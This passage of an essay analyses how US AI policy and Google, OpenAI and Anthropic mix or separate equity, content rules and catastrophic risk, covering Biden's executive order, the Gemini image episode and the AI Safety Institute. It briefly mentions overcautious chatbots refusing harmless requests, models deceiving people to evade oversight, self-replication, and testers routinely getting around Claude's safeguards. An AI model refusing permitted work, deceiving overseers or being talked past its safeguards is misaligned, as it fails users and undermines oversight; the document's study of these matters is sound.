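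The broad definition has a practical justification, since both testers do much the same work, writing hostile requests and recording the answers. But it puts equity, content harms and misuse under one term, and the order doesn't define "harmful". Someone who already suspected that AI safety meant policing what chatbots say could quote the definition accurately and take it as confirmation.

The definition of a "dual-use foundation model" is far narrower. It covers a model that its developer trained on broad data, that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and that works in many contexts. Most importantly, the model must perform well, or need only easy modification to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or national public health or safety. The administration gave three examples of such tasks:

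- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception.

The last of these is the danger that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had described for years. Bias and offensive speech are not on the list. The words "such as" allow for other examples, but those would also have to pose a serious risk on a national scale. An unfair loan model would not qualify, however much it harmed applicants. Adding safeguards to a model would not exempt it from the definition.

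### What a developer had to report

Section 4.2 of the order directed the commerce secretary to require reports from companies developing potential dual-use foundation models. Until she set more exact technical conditions, the requirement applied to general models trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, so a laboratory preparing such a training run in early 2024 would have been covered. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

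Harris and Jaikaran cite researchers who estimated that 10<sup>26</sup> operations was more than anyone had yet used to train a model, with OpenAI's GPT-4 just below. The interim rule was therefore aimed at the next generation of models. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report if their machines could in theory perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take between eleven and twelve days to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold for models, and longer in practice, because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum.

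The laboratory would have had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It would also have had to say who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) and how it guarded them against theft. Finally, it would have had to report the results of red-team tests and what it had done to meet safety objectives.

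Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Biden needed such a law because executive orders mostly direct the government itself, and this section placed demands on private companies.

At first, companies that tested their models for racial bias or other discrimination did not have to report the results. Until NIST wrote its guidance on red-teaming, due by 26 July 2024, the Biden administration required companies to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: help for non-state actors seeking biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of "software or tools to influence real or virtual events", and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. Listed beside self-replication, the phrase about influencing events more naturally describes a model that acts in the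 world through other programs, though a suspicious reader might take it to mean propaganda.

The duty was also modest. The interim rule covered tests that a company had already chosen to run, and section 4.2 gave officials no power to approve or block a model's release.

What companies would have to report after NIST issued its guidance was less clear. They would then have to report how their models did in "relevant" red-team tests based on that guidance, and the order's definition of red-teaming includes discriminatory outputs. NIST was also supposed to help developers assess the "trustworthiness" of dual-use models, and according to the Blueprint, NIST's risk framework treated the reduction of harmful bias as one mark of a trustworthy system. NIST could therefore have added bias tests to a report required under a defence statute without any change to the order. This possibility is the best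 textual evidence for the bundling argument in the part of the order that deals with frontier risk. It was only a possibility, though, and a critic who treated it as the purpose of section 4.2 would have had to ignore the four subjects that the administration named.

A neighbouring duty in section 4.1 left no such room. It required the Department of Energy to develop tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats, and limited the work "solely" to guarding against those threats.

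### Duties on discrimination and on synthetic content

Section 7, on equity and civil rights, instead placed most of its duties on officials who oversee the users of AI, such as police forces, landlords, employers and benefits offices. The Biden administration gave the attorney general a year to report on AI in sentencing, parole, police surveillance and prisons. The Department of Labor had to publish guidance for federal contractors on hiring software, and the housing department had to explain how existing law applies to tenant screening and online housing advertisements.

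Much of section 7 concerned "unlawful discrimination", which existing law already prohibited, but some of it went further. The health and agriculture departments had to promote or enable analysis of whether automated benefits systems produced "equitable" outcomes. Many conservatives object to that standard because it judges a system by its results for groups rather than its treatment of individuals. The equity principle also used combative language, pledging that the administration "cannot—and will not—tolerate" the use of AI against people already denied equal opportunity. Republicans could read section 7 accurately and still dislike it, but none of its duties required chatbot developers to change what their chatbots would say.

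Section 4.5 deals with synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that software has generated or heavily altered. The commerce secretary had 240 days to report on ways to trace where content came from, label and detect AI-generated material, and prevent generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Guidance on these tools would follow, and then the budget office would tell agencies how to label the government's own content so that the public could trust official videos.

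Section 4.5 did not mention hate speech or misinformation, and it placed no duty on social media platforms. The order's opening paragraph mentions disinformation, but none of the duties in sections 4 to 9 do. Someone who shares Andreessen's view that systems for restricting the worst content always expand could still distrust a federal effort to trace and label media. That distrust would rest on a prediction about later governments, which no one can check against the order's text.

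The placement of section 4.5 is more awkward for the administration's defenders. It falls under "Ensuring the Safety and Security of AI Technology", directly after the section on weapons of mass destruction. The order gives equity its own section but groups content harms with frontier risk.

### Where the agendas meet

The order most clearly combines equity, content harms and danger in section 10, on the government's own use of AI. There, the Biden administration told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to recommend safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs" from generative AI. "Inflammatory" is a word that could appear in a social network's content rules. The preceding item called for red-teaming methods developed with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which House Republicans had accused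 in June 2023 of helping to censor Americans online.

This clause would give a conservative a stronger argument that the order threatened speech than anything in section 4. But it covered only OMB's recommendations to federal agencies about their own systems, and a benefits office has good reason not to want a chatbot that misleads or insults claimants. Still, the government is a very large customer, so a supplier might have found it cheaper to build the same safeguards into the product it sold to everyone. That is a guess about incentives, and the order's text cannot show that any supplier did so.

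Two smaller passages also make the terms less clear. The order required the health department to create an "AI safety program" to record clinical errors and other incidents, including harm "through bias or discrimination". This makes sense in medicine, where a tool that misses a disease in Black patients can kill them, but it still means that the order itself applied "AI safety" to bias. The order also required the Department of Education to advise schools on designing AI to "enhance trust and safety". Internet companies use "trust and safety" as a name for content moderation, although here the words probably had only their ordinary meaning.

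Where Biden cited the Blueprint in the order matters for the bundling argument. He cited it under the equity principle and again in section 10, which made some of its practices "required minimum" practices for agencies whose AI affects people's rights or safety. Part of a non-binding paper became binding on the government. He did not cite it in section 4, and the Blueprint's broad idea of a safe system never became the test for a dual-use foundation model.

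The order brought equity and frontier risk into one document, which the Blueprint had not done, but it mostly assigned them to different agencies and relied on different laws for each. The main exception is NIST, which had to write both guidance for dual-use models under section 4 and tools for the rights and safety practices in section 10. The definition of red-teaming and the clause on chatbot outputs do combine the language of equity and frontier risk. However, no provision in force on the day of signing required a developer to test for bias and weapons risks together.

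### Kamala Harris in London

Vice President Kamala Harris merged the meanings of "safety" more than the order did. In a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the first day of Britain's AI safety summit, she began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons. She acknowledged that people call these threats existential because they could endanger humanity.

She then argued that other harms feel existential to those who suffer them. Her examples were an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She also asked whether it was not existential for democracy when AI-enabled disinformation leaves the public unable to tell fact from fiction. She concluded that a definition of AI safety had to cover the full spectrum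 of risk.

The argument depends on two senses of "existential". Losing health cover may be catastrophic for one man, but it does not threaten the species, and helping him requires very different policies from stopping a bioweapon. Harris, speaking as vice president, presented equity, content harms and frontier risk as parts of one subject. Nelson was right to cite the speech as evidence that the American approach was broad. Conservatives who concluded from it that "AI safety" included racial bias and misinformation had understood Harris correctly.

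But she named cyberattacks and bioweapons first, and in plain terms, so anyone who listened to the opening minutes would have known that her subject was not only speech. Her address therefore gives good support to critics who said AI safety bundled separate concerns together, and much less to those who said its talk of catastrophe was a cover story.

### The budget office separates rights from safety

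Less than five months later, OMB distinguished safety from rights, which the vice president had blurred together. Harris and Jaikaran date its memorandum, M-24-10, to 28 March 2024 and quote its purpose as managing risks from agencies' use of AI, "particularly those affecting the safety and rights of the public".

The memorandum defined "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI separately and listed uses that agencies should presume fell into each category. Safety-impacting uses could affect human life, the environment or critical infrastructure, such as controlling a dam or an electrical grid. Rights-impacting uses could affect civil rights, privacy, equal opportunity or access to services, such as helping police judge how likely someone is to reoffend. Agencies had to assess, test and monitor both kinds. For rights-impacting AI, they also had to check for discrimination, consult affected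 groups, and give people a way to challenge decisions.

A single system, such as a medical tool that works badly for one race, could fall into both categories. But software that only opened and closed the gates of a dam would not need an equity review. The memorandum divided the subjects more sharply than the Blueprint had, which shows that officials could separate them when they had to give agencies workable instructions.

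The memorandum is weaker evidence that the administration kept frontier risk distinct. It separated equity from safety, but "safety" still meant dams, vehicles and medical devices, and the memorandum gave catastrophic risk from the most capable models no category of its own. The guidance did not apply to national security systems. A memorandum to federal agencies was also unlikely to reach as many people as a speech by the vice president.

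### The conservative objections

In the months after Biden signed the order, conservative critics objected mainly to its provisions on equity and its use of the Defense Production Act. These objections concerned different sections, and a critic could hold either without the other.

The RedState writer who reported the test-sharing duty and then attacked the civil rights section had read the order accurately. The attack continued the complaints about equity policy made in February 2023, before the order was issued. Critics conflate safety with equity only when they use section 7, on civil rights, to characterise section 4, on safety.

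The other objection was about presidential power. By January 2024 free-market critics were arguing that Biden had misused the Defense Production Act. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, cited the law's name in arguing that Congress wrote it to help the country produce things, and that Biden was using it to restrict a new technology. Defenders could reply that section 4.2 collected information and restricted very little. The dispute has nothing to do with race or censorship. A person can think that AI might help terrorists build a weapon and still believe that Congress, not the president, should impose a reporting requirement.

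This second objection is evidence that bundling does not explain all conservative hostility, because it was aimed at the part of the order that dealt least with equity. If Biden had signed section 4 alone, critics of the order's use of the Defense Production Act would have had the same complaint. Bundling may have made the complaint more persuasive, since a defence law looks out of place in an order that also deals with housing advertisements, a contrast AIER's writer drew on. The contrast is weak as a legal point, because the act supported only the reporting duty, and the interim tests under that duty concerned weapons, cyberattacks and control of the models.

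Neither objection amounts to calling the weapons tests censorship. AIER came closest in those first weeks, but its charge of boilerplate reads as disbelief. MRC Free Speech America did call the tests censorship in its 2025 list.

The Republican Party's official position fell between the two. Its July 2024 platform promised to repeal the order because, it said, the order hindered innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". The party instead supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The complaint about left-wing ideas fits section 7, and the complaint about innovation fits section 4.2. The reference to free speech is harder to match to the order's text. Its best support is the clause on "inflammatory" outputs, which concerned the government's own chatbots, and perhaps the definition of red-teaming.

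A party platform is too short to go through an order section by section, so the lack of detail is weak evidence that the party was hiding anything. But the platform promised to repeal the entire order. Repeal would end the equity provisions that conservatives had attacked from the start. It would also end a requirement the platform did not mention, to report tests of whether AI could help people make biological weapons.

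## Company safety teams and Google's Gemini images

Few voters read executive orders on AI, but by early 2024 many people had used a chatbot that refused a request or lectured them. If the companies that made these chatbots had treated frontier risk and rules about speech and race as one subject, conservatives could have learned to equate the two from the products alone. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly assigned the two subjects to different staff, but they mixed them more in their safety documents and most of all in how they trained their models.

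### Google's teams before the images

Google's work on fairness in AI is much older than Biden's order. Jen Gennai had worked on it there since 2014, according to a speaker biography from Stanford Law School. She set up an "Ethical ML" (machine learning) team inside Trust and Safety, and in 2018 she founded a separate team, Responsible Innovation, to check products against Google's published AI Principles. A conservative would have been right to call Responsible Innovation an equity team, since it drew on experts in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*.

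A second group, Google's centre for responsible AI research and engineering, studied similar subjects. Google put Marian Croak in charge of the new centre in February 2021, after the bitter departure of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. Croak reported to Jeff Dean, who ran Google AI. Fortune (2021) quoted her asking, "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?"

Most of Google's frontier-risk staff worked at Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds the Gemini models. DeepMind had its own, similarly named review team, Responsible Development and Innovation. The team assessed each model for a wide range of harms beyond catastrophic ones, including hateful output, surveillance and risks to child safety. A Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the team's work.

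In January 2024, Google broke up Gennai's Responsible Innovation team. She left her post, and about 90% of the staff moved to Trust and Safety. The move did merge an ethics group with the people who police content, but it had little to do with frontier risk. Responsible Innovation had been in the compliance office of Google's global affairs division, according to a Wired excerpt in OODA Loop's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*. Trust and Safety was also part of global affairs, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, so most of the staff changed teams without leaving the division.

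Employees worried that Google was weakening its ethics reviews by transferring the Responsible Innovation team. The team had carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of Bard, the chatbot later renamed Gemini. A conservative could see the same transfer as a takeover of AI by content moderators, but neither concern was about weapons or loss of control of AI.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

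OpenAI divided its safety work partly by how far ahead each team looked. By December 2023, Safety Systems dealt with misuse of current products such as ChatGPT, Preparedness studied the dangers of frontier models, and Superalignment worked on controlling future systems more intelligent than people. The company also had a trust and safety team, which reported for a time to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, after its head left in July 2023.

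The teams also had different lines of authority. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led Superalignment. Preparedness sent its findings to an internal advisory group, which made recommendations to the company's leadership, and the board could overrule the leadership's decisions. This division of labour was close to the one Albergotti wanted from governments. It did not last long, because OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024 after both leaders resigned.

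Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely out of concern about frontier risk. A trust and safety team enforced its usage rules, a "frontier red team" tested models for dangerous abilities, and a societal impacts team studied bias. In December 2023, Anthropic researchers reported that, without correction, Claude 2 sometimes favoured women and non-white people when asked to make hypothetical decisions on matters such as loans and job offers. Research on bias could thus produce findings that critics of "woke" AI could use.

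### Broad documents and narrow ones

A critic would have found much more mixing of different kinds of risk in the companies' publications. In March 2023, OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4, describing the model's risks and what the company had done about them. Its single list of safety challenges included hallucinations, harmful content, unfair treatment of social groups, disinformation, weapons, privacy, cyberattacks, "risky emergent behaviors", economic effects and overreliance.

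One comparison in the card showed how an early version of the model and the finished one answered the same prompts. The prompts included a request for ways to kill as many people as possible with one dollar and a request for antisemitic statements that Twitter's filters would miss. A reader could reasonably conclude that OpenAI saw both as the same kind of problem. The card came out more than seven months before Biden's order, so the order cannot explain the card's breadth.

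OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which followed in December 2023, was far narrower. It tracked four dangers:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- persuasion;
- a model's ability to act on its own.

Under its framework, OpenAI would rate each danger from low to critical and release a model only if every rating, after safeguards, was medium or lower. The dangers it rated did not include hate speech or bias. The closest to a speech issue was persuasion, a model's power to change what people believe, which OpenAI stopped tracking under the framework in April 2025.

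Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was narrower still. It set out "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model would reach the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting autonomously. Insulting users would not affect its level. Anthropic would have to protect a third-level model better against theft and abuse.

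By the end of 2023, two leading companies had published documents on frontier risk that said almost nothing about race or offensive speech. These documents support the erasure argument, because anyone who read them could see that frontier risk could be separated from those subjects. But most users encountered the companies' safety work when a chatbot refused a request, and few would have looked up a policy on safety levels.

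The Biden administration encouraged AI companies to bundle dangerous capabilities and bias in one document, although OpenAI had already written such a document without being asked. In July 2023, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included publishing reports on major new models. Fortune (2025) quotes the terms, under which a report should cover tests for dangerous capabilities as well as "societal risks such as fairness and bias".

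*Gemini* (2023), the Gemini Team's main report on Google's first Gemini models, describes safety policies covering child sexual abuse material, hate speech, harassment and guidance on making weapons. The same passage adds the aim of reducing bias through guidelines on "providing content that reflects our global user base".

Google separated dangerous capabilities from content more clearly in its tests than in its policies. To test for what it called "dangerous capabilities", its staff gave the models hacking exercises, checked whether they could deceive people in conversation, and tried them on tasks relevant to acquiring resources and improving themselves. They also asked the models 50 hostile questions about each of three risks (biological, radiological and nuclear) and had experts judge how accurate and usable the answers were. Google concluded that the models were unlikely to give information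 that would lead to catastrophic harm. It ran content tests on every version it released in a product, but ran dangerous-capability tests only on selected versions with greater or new abilities.

### One method for slurs and weapons recipes

The agendas overlap most in training. A language model that has only learned to predict text will continue almost anything, including a racist joke or instructions for a nerve agent. Developers therefore train it further to refuse some requests. The *Gemini* report describes the procedure:

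1. Staff listed about 20 types of harm, such as hate speech, unfounded medical advice and suggestions of dangerous behaviour.
2. They collected requests likely to draw out each type, some from policy experts and engineers and others from language models.
3. They prepared good answers for the model to imitate. People wrote some, and for others a language model revised its own drafts according to written rules based on Google's content policies.
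4. They collected judgments about which of several answers was better and trained a second model to predict them. The main model then practised on new requests and received a higher reward when the second model rated its answer well.

Only the first step depends on which harms the company wants to prevent. After that, a request for a slur and a request for a weapons recipe are in the same collection, and the same training teaches the model to refuse both.

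Using the same procedure for different subjects can also spread caution from one to another. An earlier version of *Gemini* says that Google combined separate scores for helpfulness, factuality and safety into a weighted total. If engineers raise the weight on safety, the model may become more guarded about both jokes and chemistry. Google's staff knew of this danger and noted that a flat refusal is harmless but doesn't help the user.

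Google's own example of a safer and more helpful answer would not have reassured a critic. Someone asked for a credible-looking web page stating that the Earth is flat. An older version of Bard wrote one. The newer model's reply called the project "ethically questionable", warned about misinformation and advised thorough research, although it also suggested how to label a satirical page. Many users would have found this reply preachy, and the request threatened nobody's life.

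Developers can use the same method to pursue different agendas. In *Constitutional AI*, the research that partly inspired Google's procedure, Anthropic researchers had a model correct itself against written principles, and a developer can choose whatever principles it likes. Google's rules told the model not to take sides on controversial subjects such as elections, which is close to what many conservatives wanted from it. Becher (2025) reports in *Is Your Chatbot Really ‘Woke’?* that Monika Malik, an AI engineer at AT&T, said developers could relax particular refusals and admit a wider range of viewpoints while still blocking illegal or harmful requests. If so, a company could remove its restrictions on hate speech and keep those on nerve agents.

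Refusal training also matters much less for frontier risk than for content harms. It can make a model refuse dangerous requests, but a thief who steals the model can remove the training, and refusal training offers little protection against a model that has learned to deceive its developers. The Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy focus largely on measuring what a model could do, including for people who would misuse it. An offensive chatbot does harm only through what it says, so training it to say something else removes most of the harm.

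Google only partly merged its rules against dangerous content with its other content rules. It used one list of policies and one training procedure for both, so critics of refusals were criticising a system that also blocked weapons recipes. But they could seek changes to the other rules without opposing that block.

### What users saw in February 2024

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating images of people at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) also describes the chatbot's apparent refusal to produce images of white people. Google disabled images of people on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

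The next day, a senior vice president explained the fault in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that the feature relied on a separate model, Imagen 2, and that Google had tuned the feature to avoid the mistakes of earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Because Google has users all over the world, it also wanted requests for football players, or for someone walking a dog, to show people of more than one ethnicity.

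The tuning for variety did not account for requests where variety made no sense, such as those for people in a particular historical setting. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan said that Google had never wanted it to refuse to show any particular group, and that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one. He did not explain what the tuning consisted of.

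This account comes from a company trying to limit the damage, but it fits what users saw. It also supports part of the conservative complaint, because Google had deliberately adjusted its product to show a range of ethnicities, and the adjustment produced historically false images. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, conceded more than his colleague. In a note to staff that NPR reviewed, he wrote that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias". He called this completely unacceptable and promised structural changes and better testing before launches (Michigan Public, 2024).

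Gemini's images were a failure of equity policy, in the broad sense of how a product represents groups, and clumsy content rules made it worse. Critics who said so were not confusing separate issues, but they went further when they blamed the government or people who worry that AI could cause human extinction.

### The claim that Biden's order was responsible

The best-known version of the charge against the government, The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation*, relies on a Google paper from "early 2024". The writer claimed that the paper documented the intentional fine-tuning behind Gemini's "anti-white ideology", and that it cited Biden's order as "outlining" the standards for building the "Responsible AI" team that did the tuning.

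After Trump won the election that November, Brian Chau repeated the claim in Blaze Media's *Trump's AI vision*. Chau ran the group Alliance for the Future and wrote the newsletter From the New World. In his version, Google had "openly stated" that it was adhering to the order's requirements. He dated the paper to early 2023, before the order existed. He probably meant early 2024, but that date doesn't make the claim accurate either.

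Neither writer gave the paper's title, but Chau named three tests that it cites: WinoBias, RealToxicityPrompts and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. All three appear in the current version of *Gemini*. Google published a report on a later model, Gemini 1.5, in the same months, so it is not quite certain that they meant *Gemini*.

The Gemini report's safety chapter cites the order once, in a passage about outside testers. Google said it chose independent groups with expertise in areas "including those outlined within" the July 2023 commitments, the order and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement from Britain's AI safety summit. The areas were autonomous replication, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and "societal risks", which included harms of representation but also neutrality and factuality.

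Those groups designed their own tests and ran them on a version of Gemini that Google had already fine-tuned. So the order at most helped determine whom Google invited to examine a finished model. Google did not write that it was following the order's requirements or connect the order with the creation of any team. Its research division did have Responsible AI teams, but Croak was appointed to lead that work more than two and a half years before Biden signed the order.

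The chapter also covers the wrong product. Google assessed models that produced text from text, images or video, but Imagen 2 made the pictures that caused the uproar. A description of how Google trained Gemini to answer questions therefore cannot show how it tuned image generation.

A similar weakness affects Chau's claim that the tests "induce forced racial balancing" and had probably contributed to the images. The tests measure text, and researchers published them between 2018 and 2021. Most check whether a model relies on a stereotype, such as one about which jobs women do, when it answers a question. On the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, Google used a scale from −1, for answers that counter stereotypes, to 1, for answers that reinforce them. Gemini's average was close to zero. A model that reversed every stereotype would have scored near −1, so the scale would have shown overcorrection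 of the kind users saw in the pictures.

A developer could still overcorrect while trying to improve such a score, and Google wanted new measures that went "beyond binary gender and common stereotypes". A conservative might well object to that goal, but nothing in the report indicates that the goal came from the federal government.

The order looks even less important in an earlier version of the *Gemini* report. In the corresponding passage, Google named only the July 2023 commitments as a source of topics for its outside testers. It evidently added the order and the Bletchley Declaration later, to an account of work already under way.

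The Federalist's writer fell back on the argument that a captured executive branch can exert "informal pressure" without any law. This is harder to disprove. Google agreed in the 2023 commitments to discuss fairness and bias, and a company that wants to stay on good terms with the White House may do more than it has promised. The commitments would have supported the writer's case better than the order did, but they dealt with reporting on bias and did not specify what companies' pictures should look like.

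OpenAI's history also suggests that the government was not the main cause. In July 2022, three months before the Blueprint came out, OpenAI announced in "Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2" that its image generator would show a more diverse range of people when a user asked for, say, a firefighter without specifying race or gender. The technique that later embarrassed Google was therefore familiar in the industry, and OpenAI had already presented it as a safety improvement. Commercial motives can adequately explain the change, because a product that draws every doctor as a white man will annoy customers in much of the world.

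The order itself gave Google no reason to change Gemini's images, because in February 2024 the order's reporting rule did not yet cover tests for bias.

The writers may have known that the claim was wrong. The Federalist's use of "outlining" suggests that its writer had seen the passage, and in the current version a list that begins with autonomous replication and weapons comes directly below it, so anyone who read that far had the distinction in front of them. But Chau's mistaken date suggests carelessness, and people often remember a citation as more damning than it was. The evidence that the writers deliberately erased the distinction is stronger here than in the MRC entry, but it falls short of proof.

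### Whether frontier-risk staff were involved

The Federalist blamed effective altruists as well as the order. It said they had played "a crucial role in bringing together a coalition of leftist issues groups" in the administration, and it cited Gemini as an example of the censorship it said had resulted. This is conflation in the strict sense, because it holds people who worry about human extinction responsible for how Gemini's images depicted the ethnicity of Vikings.

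No published account of the Gemini image episode shows Google's dangerous-capability researchers taking part. The Star's *Google trims jobs in trust and safety* (2024) quotes an email in which a Google leader asked the Trust and Safety team for volunteers to stand by for emergency tests of Gemini, which the email called "rapid adversarial testing". Some of them worked over a weekend while Google was cutting jobs in the same team. None of Google's dangerous-capability tests concerned pictures of people, and the company did not publish its policy on frontier risk, the Frontier Safety Framework, until May 2024.

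The timing made the difference harder to explain, though. On the day Google switched off the pictures, WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024) reported on a new DeepMind group that included a team for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could perform any task a person can. According to Innovation Village, the group's first priorities also included preventing bad medical advice, protecting children and stopping the amplification of bias and injustice. Its leader, Anca Dragan, told TechCrunch that the work aimed to help models understand human preferences and allow for the "plurality" of human values.

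DeepMind had therefore put bias and the control of superhuman systems under one leader and one label, in the same week that people across the country were mocking Google's treatment of race. There is no sign that the new group had worked on the images. But a reader of both stories could correctly conclude that Google's "AI safety" label covered racial balance. Two weeks later Albergotti observed that decisions about which ethnicities an image generator should show were now part of AI safety.

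Google responded to the scandal by reorganizing its responsibility teams. In April 2024, Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google's research division would move to DeepMind, to be closer to where the company built its models. Other responsibility teams had recently joined Trust and Safety. Pichai wanted clearer accountability and more testing. The move to DeepMind put some of Google's fairness researchers in the same laboratory as its AGI safety researchers.

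Like OpenAI, Google came to have a broad document on responsible AI for the public and a narrow one on catastrophic risks. Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024), published that May with a foreword by the head of Trust and Safety, covered fairness, content safety and dangerous capabilities together. The Frontier Safety Framework, published the same month, covered only severe risks. In its next annual report on responsible AI, Google (2025) listed the framework separately from its policy on security and privacy.

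### The three companies in 2026

The divisions between teams have become less clear since then. At the start of 2026, OpenAI was looking for a new head of preparedness to lead its study of catastrophic dangers. The job was in Safety Systems, the group that once dealt mainly with the misuse of current products. Sam Altman, the chief executive, mentioned mental health as well as computer security when he announced the vacancy.

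Anthropic began the year with a team called Safeguards, whose work it had described in August 2025. This one team handled all three agendas by writing and enforcing rules for users, assessing whether new models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, and testing them for political and demographic bias. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remained a separate document.

Google made the largest change. In August 2026, news came out that it would move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy and that included Trust and Safety in 2024. Darth Sahara (2026), reporting for the Russian technology site iXBT in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, described the staff as specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats. In 2024, the ethics reviewers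 had changed teams within global affairs, but DeepMind had kept its own risk assessors, some of whom were now to move.

Some employees feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at finding risks and cybersecurity threats in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Google planned the move for early September, more than nineteen months after Trump revoked Biden's order and over a year after he signed his own order against "woke AI". Google was therefore not trying to comply with Biden's equity policy when it decided to put weapons experts closer to its lobbyists.

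## The US AI Safety Institute and the Senate bill to authorize it

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. The institute was the federal government's counterpart to Google's dangerous-capability testers. Most of its first tasks came from Executive Order 14110, although the order does not mention an institute. Its remit was broad enough to cover all three agendas, but its published tests dealt only with frontier risk.

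### A broad remit and narrow tests

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described the institute's initial mission as research on measuring AI safety, safety evaluations of models, and guidelines on testing and reducing risk. The guidelines would include ways to authenticate content and detect AI-generated material, so the institute's work included one content issue from the start. The description did not limit "safety" to catastrophe, so an official could have read it as permission to test loan models for bias. In May 2024 NAIAC recommended something close to that. The institute's own goals, published the same month, were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support other organisations in the field, and they did not specify which harms counted.

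More than 200 companies, universities and other groups joined a consortium that began advising the institute in February 2024. The Commerce Department wanted the consortium's help with guidelines on red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, safety and security, and watermarking (hiding a mark in AI-generated content so that software can recognise it later). A member could have worked on racial bias as part of risk management and on bioweapons as part of capability evaluations.

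The institute's priorities were clearer from its choice of staff. In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that might threaten national security. Christiano had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI and had helped develop the method of training a model on human judgments that Google later used for Gemini. He had also said publicly that he saw a substantial chance of AI ending in catastrophe.

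In March 2024, before Christiano's appointment was official, VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that NIST staff members had threatened to resign because they thought his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. It is unknown how many staff members felt this way. Their complaint was nearly the opposite of the one about "woke" AI, since they feared that the institute would focus too much on human extinction.

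Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Together with Britain's institute, it evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and the two institutes published their results that November and December. Both evaluations covered three subjects:

- biological knowledge and tasks that someone could misuse;
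- cyberattacks;
- software and AI development, which matters for frontier risk because a model that is good at AI research might speed up the creation of its successors.

The testers also tried to get around the safeguards that make Claude refuse dangerous requests, and routinely succeeded. They found that o1 performed about as well on cyberattack tasks as the best models they compared it with, though it also solved a few cryptography problems that the others didn't. Neither evaluation measured racial bias, hate speech or misinformation. In November the institute also set up a task force with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, among others, to test AI for national security risks.

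The institute's main guidance document, a July 2024 draft on the misuse of dual-use foundation models, was a little broader. It advised developers to prepare for people who want help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for people who want child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images of real people. The last two are content harms, though few conservatives would call preventing them censorship.

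The institute's testing separated frontier risk from equity more strictly than the Biden administration's order or Google's training had. Critics could not have known this in the summer of 2024 because the institute had not yet published any evaluations. They could see its broad mission, Christiano's job description and, from late July, the draft on misuse, as well as a much longer document from another part of NIST.

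### NIST's generative AI profile

On 26 July 2024, the Commerce Department announced the institute's draft along with several products from other parts of NIST. One was the Generative AI Profile, a guide to applying NIST's voluntary AI risk management framework to chatbots, image generators and similar systems. NIST says on its web page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) that it developed the profile "in part to fulfill" Biden's order.

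NIST, not the institute, published the profile, but the two were closely connected. The profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024), had eight authors, including Elham Tabassi, who was also the institute's chief technology officer. A senator's aide who read the department's announcement would have needed some care to work out which office had written what.

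According to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, the profile suggests more than 200 actions across twelve categories of risk. The table lists the categories alphabetically, as NIST does, so their order is not a ranking.

| Risk in the profile | What it covers | Agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information or capabilities | Help with weapons | Frontier risk |
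| Confabulation | False answers that users may believe | None of the three |
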